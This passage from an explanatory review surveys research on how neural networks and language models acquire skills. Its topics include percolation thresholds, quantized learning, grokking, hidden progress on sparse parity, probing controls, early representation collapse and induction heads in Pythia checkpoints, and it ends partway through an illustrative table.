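- **Relative constraints.** At about step 1,000, it went from almost never obeying these to almost always obeying them. The loss dropped on every task, and shortly afterwards performance on unscrambling and on writing from given words jumped.
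- **Descriptive constraints.** The network stayed near 10% on these, which is what guessing among ten classes would give, until somewhere around step 10,000. It then improved slowly, to between 30% and 35%.

The researchers estimate that a network relying on memorized pairs could have reached 20% at best, so this one must have been accepting correct pairs it had never seen together. However, the curve bent at the start of the third phase rather than jumping. The experiment therefore contains both a sudden change and a gradual one, though both involve learning which words belong together.

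### When the links join up

A network might infer that a lawyer can be stoic from links between other words, even if no sentence has said so. In the researchers' example, the data link both "man" and "lawyer" to "walk", and link "man" to "stoic", so a chain runs from "lawyer" through "walk" and "man" to "stoic". No chain leads from "lawyer" to "ring", which applies to telephones.

Percolation theory studies when such chains connect. Each entity and each property can be drawn as a dot, with a line between each pair that has appeared together. With few lines, the dots form many small clusters. Once the density of lines passes a threshold, one large cluster forms that contains a substantial share of the dots. Lubana and colleagues propose that the model starts to generalize at about this point.

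A short argument gives the threshold. Let |E| be the number of entities, |K| the number of properties, and *d* the fraction of possible pairs that have a line. An entity connects to about *d*|K| properties, and each of those connects to about *d*|E| entities, so following two lines leads from one entity to about *d*²|E||K| others. Below one, chains tend to die out, and above one they keep spreading. Setting this number to one gives

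*d* = 1/√(|E||K|)

For a single class, with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, the threshold is about 0.0025, or roughly 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs.

The number of pairs needed is √(|E||K|), so quadrupling the number of properties should double it, and the network should start to generalize after about twice as many steps. When the researchers varied the number of descriptive properties and divided the step count by √|K|, the points where performance on descriptive constraints began to improve lined up, as predicted. The timing of improvement on grammar and relative constraints did not change with the number of descriptive properties, as expected if the network learns them separately.

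Unscrambling did not follow the prediction. For sentences that depend on descriptive constraints, the starting points lined up only after dividing by |K| to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties meant a delay about eight times as long. With twice as many entities, the exponent rose to nearly 2. The researchers cannot explain this, though they suspect that unscrambling needs additional machinery whose learning interacts with the complexity of the language. The theory therefore predicts how the timing of the underlying structure changes, but not the timing of a skill that uses it, which is usually what people want to forecast. It also gives only a proportion, so it cannot predict whether the bend will come near step 1,000 or step 10,000.

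Percolation plausibly explains why an improvement might be sudden in one respect and gradual in another. In the usual version of the theory, the large cluster starts growing abruptly at the threshold, but its size increases steadily from zero as more lines appear. Lubana and colleagues suggest looking for similar structures in the checkpoints of the Pythia language models, but leave that to future work.

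### Many small jumps under a smooth loss

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why a language model's overall loss falls smoothly while some of its abilities seem to appear suddenly. It proposes that knowledge comes in units, called quanta, that a network either has or lacks entirely, and that the network learns the most frequently useful units first. If the *k*th unit is useful with a frequency proportional to *k*^−(α+1), where α is positive, then after the network has learned *n* units, the loss it can still remove is proportional to *n*^−α. The overall loss therefore falls smoothly even though the network learns each unit suddenly.

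In one constructed example, a network was trained on 500 small tasks. Each task was to determine whether the number of 1s in three particular positions, out of 100, was odd or even. Some tasks came up far more often than others. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different tasks, while the average loss across all tasks fell smoothly.

When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on real language, the loss on some tokens fell sharply at one size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. They call this second group polygenic, a term from genetics, meaning that many units contribute to the prediction. This interpretation is hard to test, because learning without discrete steps would look much the same. They acknowledge this and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything is discrete. The sharp drops might also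 be noise, since there was only one training run at each size.

In this model a skill appears late because its units are rare, while in Okawa and colleagues' toy model it appears late because it has many parts. Both explanations could be true. A skill would appear suddenly if its units came close together in the learning order, and would improve gradually if they were spread out.

### Parts that help, and wholes that come first

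Neither model includes the possibility that learning one part makes another easier to learn. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen. The researchers trained a small network on three tasks using strings of 32 bits: saying whether the number of 1s was odd in bits 1 and 2, in bits 3 and 4, and in all four of those bits together. The network began to improve on the third task right after it had mastered the other two. When the researchers replaced the third task with one about four unrelated bits, the network learned it much later, so mastering the first two tasks had evidently made the original third task easier to learn.

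The same paper questions how much rarity matters. In a test with two unrelated tasks, the rarer one took only about twice as long to learn, whereas the simplest version of the quantization model implies that a task ten times rarer takes ten times as long. The researchers used Adam, a common training method that rescales weight updates and can thereby keep a rare task from falling so far behind.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) extend the quantization model to skills that depend on other skills in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. In their model, the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network has already learned, divided by how often the data require it. They tested this on combined tasks where the answer is 0 if both parts are 1, and 1 otherwise. Before a network learns either part, its best strategy is to give the answer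 1 a probability of 75%, for an average loss of 0.81 bits (guessing a fair coin toss gives a loss of one bit). After learning one part, it can answer correctly whenever that part is 0 but has to guess when it is 1, so its average loss is 0.5 bits. On one task, the loss did pause near 0.5 bits, then dropped again when the network learned the other part.

In the odd-or-even tasks, by contrast, knowing whether the first two bits contain an odd number of 1s doesn't help predict whether all four do, so the loss on the combined task stays at one bit until the network can handle both pairs. Even a continuous score can therefore fail to reflect progress on the parts, depending on how the task combines them.

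A network can also learn a combined skill before one of its parts. When examples of the combined answer and of one of its parts were about equally common in the training data, the network learned the part first. When examples of the combined answer were five times as common, the network mostly learned the combined answer first, apparently by computing it directly. A network may therefore learn a skill without combining the parts that a person would see in it.

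### Do language models need the parts first?

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed open language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters through pretraining. They wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 that chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". In 54 of 76 comparisons, the combined task reached the accuracy threshold no earlier than either of its parts. It reached the threshold before one part in 19 comparisons and before both in three, all of which involved taking the first letter of a word.

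This is moderate evidence that the parts come first. "No earlier" includes ties, and with only about 20 checkpoints per model, some ties may hide cases where the combined skill came before one of its parts. The usual order would also appear if learning the parts gave the model no head start on the combined task. A model that gets each of two independent steps right 80% of the time gets both right only 64% of the time, so it would reach 80% on the combined task later than on the individual steps.

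Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) tested that multiplication on finished models in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*. They joined pairs of school maths problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. A model that solves 90% of each kind separately should solve 81% of the pairs. Most models did worse than that, and small, cheap ones fell furthest short. Models often solved the first problem and then missed a detail in the second.

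The shortfall has shrunk in some later models but not disappeared. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) looked at examples where a model could do every step separately. The smallest Llama 3 model failed 72% of the combined questions and the largest failed 39%. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering, failed 18%, while GPT-4o, which does not, failed 49%. *AgentCoMa* (2025) tested tasks that mix common sense with arithmetic. In about three quarters of the cases models failed, they could do both steps separately. The gap between doing the steps and doing the whole task was just as large for reasoning models. People without special expertise did about as well on the whole task as on its steps.

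Part of the gap comes from grading. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) classified 33% to 48% of its families of maths problems, depending on the model, as cases where a model could do the steps but not the whole problem. Removing marking and formatting errors cut this to between 24% and 37%. The choice of test questions can also contribute to the gap. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model scored 100% on single operations but 81% on pairs of operations at the same length. However, 19 of the 100 pairs repeated an operation, which never happened in training, so those pairs could account for every failure.

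Even with these deductions, models seem to have to learn how to combine steps as well as the steps themselves. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned individual functions, such as *f* and *g*, but never saw *f*(*g*(*x*)). Reinforcement learning later helped them learn the combination and use it in new settings. In the toy model, a skill with five parts may therefore have a sixth, combining them, which may be hard to learn until the model has learned the others.

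Zhao and colleagues offer a rival explanation, based on chance, for jumps across model sizes. In their addition experiments, the first successes on longer numbers appeared once networks had three layers or two attention heads per layer, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded. The jump in a single series of models may therefore come at a size well above the one at which the skill first became learnable. Parts could still matter under this explanation, because the toy formula also involves chance. It gives the share of runs that have acquired every part by a certain step.

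## Progress inside small networks while accuracy stays flat

A network whose accuracy stays flat may have learned nothing yet, or it may be building something that does not yet affect its answers. Researchers can look inside the network to find out, but only if they know what to look for, so they have done much of this work on small networks and on tasks with a known solution, such as arithmetic.

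### Finding the bits that matter

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on sparse parity, the odd-or-even puzzle that Michaud and colleagues later used for their 500 small tasks. Only *k* secret positions in a string of *n* bits affect the answer, and the network must learn which ones from random strings labeled with their answers.

A partly right guess about which positions matter is no better than chance. If four of 51 positions matter, someone who has found three of them but picks the wrong fourth will be right half the time. A blind search therefore has to test whole sets of four positions, and there are 249,900 of them. For a small fixed *k*, the number of sets of *k* positions out of *n* grows roughly in proportion to *n*ᵏ.

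Barak and colleagues tried fifteen kinds of small network on strings of up to 30 bits, of which up to four mattered. With a suitable learning rate, every kind solved the puzzle in at least a fifth of its runs. Accuracy usually stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose quickly to 100%. In two of the fifteen, the error instead fell steadily from the start.

Training time also grew roughly as a power of *n* that depended on *k*, so the average time doesn't rule out that the networks were guessing until they got lucky. But a blind search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so with 249,900 sets, about one search in a hundred would finish within 2,500 tries. Barak and colleagues ran a million training runs and saw no such early successes. When they restarted training from the same initial weights with different examples, it took about as long as before, which also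 doesn't fit a blind search.

Their explanation is that the gradient, the list of small changes to the weights that would reduce the loss, favours the right positions from the beginning. Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the answer *y* is the product of the bits that matter. The simplest case they analysed is a single neuron that adds up all the bits and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Apart from its sign, the gradient for the weight on bit *xᵢ* is the average of

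*y* × *xᵢ* × (1 if the sum of the bits is zero or more, and 0 otherwise)

If bit *i* matters, multiplying *y* by *xᵢ* cancels that bit and leaves a product of *k* − 1 bits. If it doesn't matter, the result is a product of *k* + 1 bits. The shorter product correlates more strongly with the sign of the sum. With 51 bits, four of which matter, the average is about 0.0011 in size for a bit that matters and 0.00007 for one that doesn't.

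A single example contributes +1, −1 or 0, so its noise is much larger than these averages. Over many examples, the noise partly cancels out while the signal adds up. If the gradient stayed as it was at the start, the signal would equal the noise after about 400,000 examples. In real networks the gradient changes as the weights do, but the researchers measured the gap between useful and useless bits during training and found that it stayed large. Their proof for an ordinary network requires very large batches and special starting weights, although real networks learned even from one example at a time.

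### Why the accuracy does not move

The researchers also designed an idealized network whose whole course of training they could calculate. It divides the bits into *k* groups, each with one bit that matters. It takes a weighted sum within each group and multiplies the sums together. The weights on useless bits never change, and each useful weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other useful weights. With three groups and all weights starting at 1, the useful weights at time *t* are 1/(1 − *t*). If each group has 10,000 bits, this gives:

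| Time | Weight on each useful bit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 50.9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 66% |
| 0.997 | 333 | 99.9% |

By time 0.9 each useful weight is ten times its original size, but the combined effect of the 9,999 other bits in the group still outweighs it. Barak and colleagues proved that as the groups get larger, the share of training time spent below 51% accuracy approaches 100%. The weight grows continuously but very unevenly, taking 90% of the time to grow from 1 to 10 and under 10% to grow from 10 to 333.

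For ordinary networks, researchers tracked how far the most-changed weight had moved from its starting value. This distance grew during the plateau and behaved differently in a network trained on random answers, so the movement was not just drift. A network on the plateau still cannot solve the puzzle, but it has developed part of the solution, a growing preference for the right positions.

### Memorizing first and generalizing later

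The parity networks mostly saw new examples at every step, but a network that trains repeatedly on a small fixed set can memorize the answers. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. In one experiment, a network trained on half of all division problems modulo 97. Its accuracy on those problems was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved for 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach the same level. They called this delayed generalization grokking.

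In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how such a network gets its answers. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. It fitted the training sums early on and began to answer the others correctly after about 10,000 epochs.

The trained network does addition by turning numbers into angles:

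1. It represents each number *a* by the sine and cosine of the angle 2π*ka*/113, for several values of *k*, which are called frequencies.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of *a* and *b* to get those of the angle for *a* + *b*, using identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which is highest when *c* is the right answer.
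4. It adds up the scores from all its frequencies.

The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so adding the scores together widens the gap between the right answer and the rest.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%. Deleting the ten directions in the network's activity that carry the five sines and five cosines raised the loss to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

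### Three phases of grokking

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures:

- **Restricted loss** keeps only the parts of the output that depend on *a* + *b* through the five frequencies. It falls as the algorithm becomes able to give the right answers on its own.
- **Excluded loss** removes the five frequencies and measures the loss on the training sums. It rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm for sums it had memorized.

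The measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat and low | Flat and high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

A circuit is a part of the network that carries out a particular computation. Here, the circuit formed over 8,000 epochs while the ordinary training and test losses barely changed. Test accuracy jumped only in the cleanup phase, as the network lost the memorized answers that had been interfering. The researchers attribute this to weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the weights. Weight decay favours the circuit because it can produce the same answers with smaller weights than memorization needs.

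This is the strongest evidence that an ability can form gradually before accuracy suddenly jumps. In Park and colleagues' image generators, by contrast, the hidden ability seemed to arrive abruptly.

However, the researchers had to examine the finished network to choose the five frequencies. There are about 3.8 million ways to pick five frequencies from 56, so the choice supplies about 22 bits of information that nobody would have had at epoch 5,000. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also tracked how concentrated the weights were on a few frequencies, which doesn't require knowing which ones. That measure rose sharply only during cleanup, so it would have given little warning. The researchers say they cannot predict when the jump will come.

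Restricted loss could also make a memorizing network look better than it is. Keeping only the parts that depend on *a* + *b* amounts to averaging over all pairs with the same sum, and 30% of all pairs are training examples with memorized answers. The restricted loss stayed high throughout the memorization phase, so this effect was probably small then.

The long delay depends heavily on the training setup. Nanda and colleagues found no gap between training and test loss when the network had enough data. On a different task, Power and colleagues found that when the network trained on roughly 25% to 30% of the possible examples, removing 1% made generalization take 40% to 50% longer. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images and language and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks. They link the delay to the overall size of the network's weights.

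Weight decay doesn't explain every case either. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularization, but Power and colleagues' million-step example had no weight decay. That network trained for far longer, and on small random batches, which may have had a similar effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes later work by Varma and colleagues, who explained grokking as competition between a memorizing circuit and a more efficient general one. Their theory correctly predicted that a network could also lose its ability to generalize.

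### Plateaus without memorization

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) gave small transformers new examples at every step, so memorization could not cause a delay. In their main task, the network reads 16 numbers, copies the first and then adds each neighbouring pair modulo 17. For an input beginning 3, 9, 12, the output should begin 3, 12, 4. The loss plateaued, then dropped suddenly.

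During the plateau, the network learned to copy the first number but tended to repeat a single number for the rest. It was also learning to attend to the numbers needed for each sum. Attention is the part of a transformer that brings in information from other tokens, giving some more weight than others. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that went to the needed numbers. This share was already rising between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling, and eventually reached about 80%.

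They then tested whether attention was holding the network back. When they multiplied the attention on the right numbers by ten from the start of training, the network learned sooner, and when they multiplied it by 0.5 or 0.2, the plateau lasted much longer. Starting with fully trained attention removed the plateau, but starting with the trained versions of other components did not. These experiments show that the attention measure tracks something the skill depends on, which a rising curve alone could not establish. They don't reveal a finished skill, because they supply what the network lacked.

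Attention can improve suddenly. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to produce 16 output bits, each a sparse parity of three input bits. The overall loss fell in sudden drops as the networks learned one output bit after another. At about the time of the drop they examined most closely, two attention heads switched from attending broadly to focusing on the right inputs. When they biased attention towards the right inputs, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

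A network can learn which directions in its input matter before its loss falls. Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, proved this for some two-layer networks with very small starting weights. In one experiment, the answer depended on two directions in the input. A score from 0 to 1 for how well the network had picked out both rose from 0.028 to 0.986 in the first 200 updates, while the loss stayed near 1. Kumar also fitted a new output layer to the network's features, which brought the error down to 0.829 before training and to 0.455 after 200 updates. The untrained network serves as a baseline because a newly fitted output layer can reduce the error even with random features.

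### Reading answers from internal activity

Restricted loss requires a full account of the algorithm, which researchers rarely have. A linear probe is much easier to use. Researchers record the network's internal activity on some examples, then train a simple classifier to predict the right answer from it. If the classifier succeeds when the network fails, the activity may contain information that the network isn't using.

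Billa applied this method to eight tasks: copying, reversing, sorting, comparing numbers, parity, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. Each came in three levels of difficulty, and the networks came in six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters. In all, 142 of the 144 combinations reached 50% accuracy for at least three checkpoints in a row, the study's definition of acquiring a skill. Billa trained probes on five of the six sizes. At the last checkpoint before acquisition, results for the smallest network at medium difficulty included:

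| Task | Network: whole answers right | Probe: single tokens right |
|---|---|---|
| Copying five tokens | 0% | 81% |
| Parity of six bits | 49% | 87% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 43% | 75% |
| Modular arithmetic | 46% | 79% |

The two columns use different scoring rules, which alone could explain much of the gap. A probe that independently gets each token right 75% of the time would get all three digits of an answer right 42% of the time, almost exactly the network's score on addition. The parity result is even less impressive because the networks spell out "ODD" or "EVEN" letter by letter. Someone who guesses the first letter and then spells the word correctly gets about 86% of the letters right without knowing anything about parity.

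Parity also shows a problem with the 50% threshold, because guessing between two answers already scores 50%. At the middle difficulty level, the 25-million-parameter network "acquired" the skill of comparing two-digit numbers at step 100. Always answering "LESS" would score about 49% there, so this network may not have learned to compare anything.

The scoring rules don't explain every gap. If errors were independent, a network that got 81% of tokens right would copy about 35% of five-token sequences correctly, but this network copied none. In modular arithmetic, most answers have only one digit, so the two scores should be close, but they differ by 33 points.

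The log-probability the network gave the right answer also rose much earlier than its accuracy. Some of what the probes found may therefore have been visible in its output probabilities.

### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A probe is a trained classifier, so it may learn the task from information about the input that the network merely passes along. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict it. The labels have no connection with grammar, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the score on the real task minus the score on the random labels.

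A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and learned random labels with 71.2% accuracy. The difference, called selectivity, was 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Both probes did about equally well on parts of speech, but the second could have memorized most of its answers.

A probe that cannot memorize random labels may still be able to learn a simple, genuine rule from the input, so researchers also need to probe a network with random weights. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of control on language models in *Learning to Read Out*. They trained probes on the untrained model, on the prompt's tokens alone, on random numbers, and on shuffled labels. They also generally put prompts that shared a noun or a pair of names in the same split of the data, so that a probe could not score well by recognizing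 words it had already seen.

Probe results can be convincing when the controls are good. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for parity scored almost 100%, while probes for shuffled labels stayed at 50%. Billa, by contrast, reports no random-label control, and acknowledges that probes scored highly on comparing numbers even when the network's weights were still random. Billa's study therefore gives weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than its probe scores suggest.

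Even a probe that passes these checks does not show that the network uses the information. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a wide enough set of random features lets a probe predict almost any smooth function of the input. One of the tests it proposes is whether a probe still works under new conditions.

He and colleagues tested one reason why a model might contain information that its answers don't show. A language model's last step, the output layer, converts internal activity into a score for each possible next token, and it has to be trained too. After 1,000 steps of training, the language model Pythia-1B continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" rather than "are". When the researchers passed the same internal activity through the output layer from the end of training, "are" scored higher. They also trained small models, varying the learning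 rate of the output layer alone. With a faster rate, the model's answers caught up with the probes sooner. They trained each model only once, but the result suggests that some knowledge stays hidden until the output layer has learned to express it.

### A collapse that comes before everything

Billa also looked for an internal change that could serve as a precursor, a warning that a skill was coming. The most promising measure was RankMe, which estimates how many independent directions the network's activity uses. If *pᵢ* is the share of the total strength in direction *i*, then

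RankMe = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

If activity is divided equally among ten directions, for example, this number is 10. In every network and on every task, it fell sharply during the first 200 to 1,000 steps of training and then recovered. For addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication, the low point always came before the network learned the skill at medium difficulty, so Billa reports a precursor rate of 100%.

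The 100% precursor rate was almost guaranteed, because the collapse came within the first 1,000 steps for every task, while the networks took at least 2,600 steps to acquire these three skills. The learning rate finished its planned initial increase at step 1,000 in every run, so that event would also have a precursor rate of 100%. Repeating the experiment with three random seeds gave the same rate, but it can't fix this problem.

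A useful precursor should be absent when the skill never arrives, but the smallest network's activity on multiplication collapsed as it did on the other tasks, even though the network never learned to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers. RankMe also did not predict which hard skill would come first. The result also depends on how one dates a skill. When Billa used the midpoint of the log-probability instead of accuracy, the precursor rate fell to between 22% and 33% in the three larger sizes tested.

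The depth of the collapse may still reflect something about the task. For modular arithmetic, RankMe fell to about 2 at every size. Billa connects this with the circle in Nanda and colleagues' algorithm, since a position on a circle takes two coordinates. But Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles, which take ten coordinates, and Billa's networks could not yet do modular arithmetic when their activity collapsed. Gopalani and Hu found a similar collapse on a task as simple as repeating one number, where the loss had no noticeable plateau, so the collapse may be a general feature of early training.

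Billa tested whether the collapse matters for learning by freezing one layer of the smallest network while it happened. In one run, freezing the output layer delayed learning of the hardest addition task by 14,000 steps, while freezing the input layer brought it forward by 8,000. With another random seed, freezing either layer delayed it, so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

Billa then looked for the same pattern in Pythia language models. On seven standard tests, including 26 questions on simple deductions, there was no precursor. Billa considers these tests too easy for the larger models, and searched seven more benchmarks to find a harder test of logical deduction, which requires working out the order of several objects. The 2.8-billion-parameter model scored 0% on it through step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000, the end of training. RankMe reached its low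 point at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000, about 49,000 steps before the model's score reached 24%.

This is one task, chosen because the model learned it late, so a long gap after an early collapse was inevitable. If the questions had five options, as in one common version of the test, 24% would also be close to guessing. The 410-million-parameter model showed nearly the same collapse on these questions, but its accuracy peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%, so the collapse alone would not have shown which model would learn the task.

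## Language models followed through pretraining

The Pythia models that Billa tested on logical deduction are among the few language models whose developers have published checkpoints from throughout pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Researchers can use these checkpoints to test whether language models acquire skills the way small networks do. So far they have found both sudden and gradual changes, sometimes in the same model.

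### What the public checkpoints allow

Each Pythia model was trained for 143,000 steps on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 2 million per step. Its 154 checkpoints were saved before training began, at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and every 1,000 steps after that. Some models in OLMo, a series from the research institute Ai2, have checkpoints spanning several trillion tokens, but fewer from early in training. The first public checkpoint of OLMo 1B comes after 2 billion tokens, and the first for OLMoE, a related model, comes after 20 billion.

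The spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can measure the speed of learning. Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 2,000, and the models change a lot during those steps. Later in training, an apparently sudden jump between neighbouring checkpoints could still be a gradual rise over 2 billion tokens.

Researchers also can't tell from a single run which parts of its training history were due to chance. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine more copies of each of five small Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, changing only the random seed. Average test scores were much the same across seeds, apart from two runs whose loss had spiked, but individual answers varied more. Agreement between copies of the same size ended up at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect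 agreement. If two copies would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a score of 0.5 means they gave the same answer to about five questions in eight.

### Induction heads

Early in training, transformers learn to continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If a story mentions "Marta Kowalczyk" and later says "Marta" again, a good guess for the next word is "Kowalczyk", even for a model that never saw the name in training. Treating each name as one token, two attention heads in different layers can make this guess:

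1. At every token, the first head attends to the token just before it and copies that token's identity into the current position. The position of "Kowalczyk" now carries a mark meaning "Marta came before this".
2. At the second "Marta", the second head attends to positions with that mark. This leads it to "Kowalczyk", and it raises the probability of "Kowalczyk" as the next token.

Researchers call the second head an induction head. It needs the first head's output, so the first head has to be in an earlier layer. The same two steps work on random tokens, so researchers can use those as a simple test for them.

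Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) analysed 34 transformers over the course of training in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, which made induction heads the standard example of a sudden change inside a language model. They measured how much each model used earlier text to predict later text by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. Models with more than one layer gained most of this ability in a short period early in training, when induction heads formed and the training loss showed a bump. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced the ability. For large models the evidence was mainly correlational, so the broader claim that induction heads account for most learning from context was still a hypothesis.

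Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) later found, in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, that the training time a simplified transformer needs to form an induction head grows with the square of the length of the text.

In larger models, the formation of induction heads is less clearly a single event. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) examined ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE and found induction heads within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. But the set of induction heads later changed, and only about a third of the heads that qualified either when the circuit formed or at the end of training qualified at both points. Some of the early ones became attention sinks, which attend to the first token regardless of the text, and removing them no longer affected the skill. A researcher who followed one head through training could therefore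 wrongly conclude that the model had lost the skill.

These dates are imprecise because the checkpoints are far apart. OLMoE already had induction heads in its first public checkpoint, so they could have formed at any point in the first 20 billion tokens. Xu also describes a sharp transition in OLMo 1B, where the share of heads acting as attention sinks rose from 7% to 70% between neighbouring checkpoints in the study. But those checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half the length of Pythia's training.

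### The same skill at different times

Baherwani and colleagues tested four skills in all ten seeds at each of the five Pythia sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The skills were finishing the second copy of a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two named people received something. They counted a skill as acquired once the model gave the correct next token the highest probability.

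At 160 million and 410 million parameters, the runs from all ten seeds learned to finish the repeated string, but at smaller sizes some runs never did. The successful runs learned this at very different points in training, though larger models learned it earlier on average. In the plotted runs, the probability of the right token stayed very small and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

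An all-or-nothing scoring rule can't explain that jump, because probability is a continuous measure. But the probability could have risen from one in a million to one in a hundred and still counted as "very small". The log-probability, which rose early in Billa's networks, might have shown some improvement before the jump.

Each of these results also comes from a single prompt, partly because different prompts for the same skill begin to succeed at different times, even within one training run. A benchmark score averaged over many prompts could therefore rise steadily even if the success rate on each prompt jumps.

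### Borrowing attention from the next checkpoint

To find out what had changed at the jump, Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from the first checkpoint with the skill into the last one without it. An attention head's output is *SV*, where *S* is the attention pattern, or how much attention the head gives each token, and *V* holds the information the head can take from each token. They ran both checkpoints on the same prompt and replaced a head's *S* in the earlier checkpoint with the *S* from the later one, leaving the head's *V* and all the model's weights unchanged. After testing every head separately, they excluded those that had merely shifted attention to the first token, picked the 16 others that helped most, and replaced *S* in all 16 at the same time.

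This recovered most of the jump. In the string task, two of the important heads had the attention patterns expected of an induction circuit. One attended to the previous token and the other to the token to copy. In 410-million-parameter models, the important heads for different strings overlapped nearly five times as much as expected by chance, so the models seem to use some of the same mechanisms across prompts.

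The experiment is good evidence that the rest of the earlier network was ready. Once its attention was in the right places, it could turn the information there into the correct answer. But the researchers supplied that attention, taking it from a model that could already answer that exact prompt. In a copying task the answer is somewhere in the prompt, so attention that singles out the right token nearly supplies the answer. The earlier network may still have been unable to find that token on its own.

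This is evidence that the model learned parts of the ability before the whole. It is weaker evidence that the model already had the complete ability and ordinary prompts failed to bring it out. The borrowed patterns also came from the next checkpoint, usually 1,000 steps later, so the experiment doesn't show that the other parts had been ready for long.

### Why the right pattern is hard to find

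Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so the same team also built tasks that do. One is their sparse parity task, in which each of 16 output bits depends on three of 16 input bits. Written as a formula, it is what they call a sparse linear map:

*y* = *Ax* mod 2

Here *x* is the input, *y* is the output, and *A* is a fixed table of zeros and ones, with three ones in each row to mark the input bits that matter. The hard part is finding those bits. Networks found them one row at a time, and the order and timing varied between seeds.

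Longer inputs made the search much harder. With 8-bit inputs, networks learned the task regardless of how many bits each output depended on. With 16 bits, they struggled when each output depended on about half of them. With 32, they made almost no progress in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on just one bit or on all of them. The difficulty roughly matches the number of possible bit combinations. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose eight, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32.

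In a second task, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before. The plateau lasted longer with longer rows, and with 512 cells the networks made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased attention towards the relevant cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps for all row lengths.

Networks with more attention heads did better on both tasks. The researchers suggest that each head gives the network a separate chance of finding the pattern, which would explain both the role of luck and the advantage of larger models in the Pythia runs. This is still a guess, because larger Pythia models differ in more than their number of heads, and adding layers made the linear map harder to learn.

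### One size, two outcomes

Luck played a similar role in the addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues, where some networks of a given size could handle longer numbers and others couldn't. A made-up example shows how such a split can distort a graph. Suppose a successful network scores 95%, a failed one scores 5%, and larger networks succeed more often:

| Model size | Share of seeds that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
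|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 14% | 5% |
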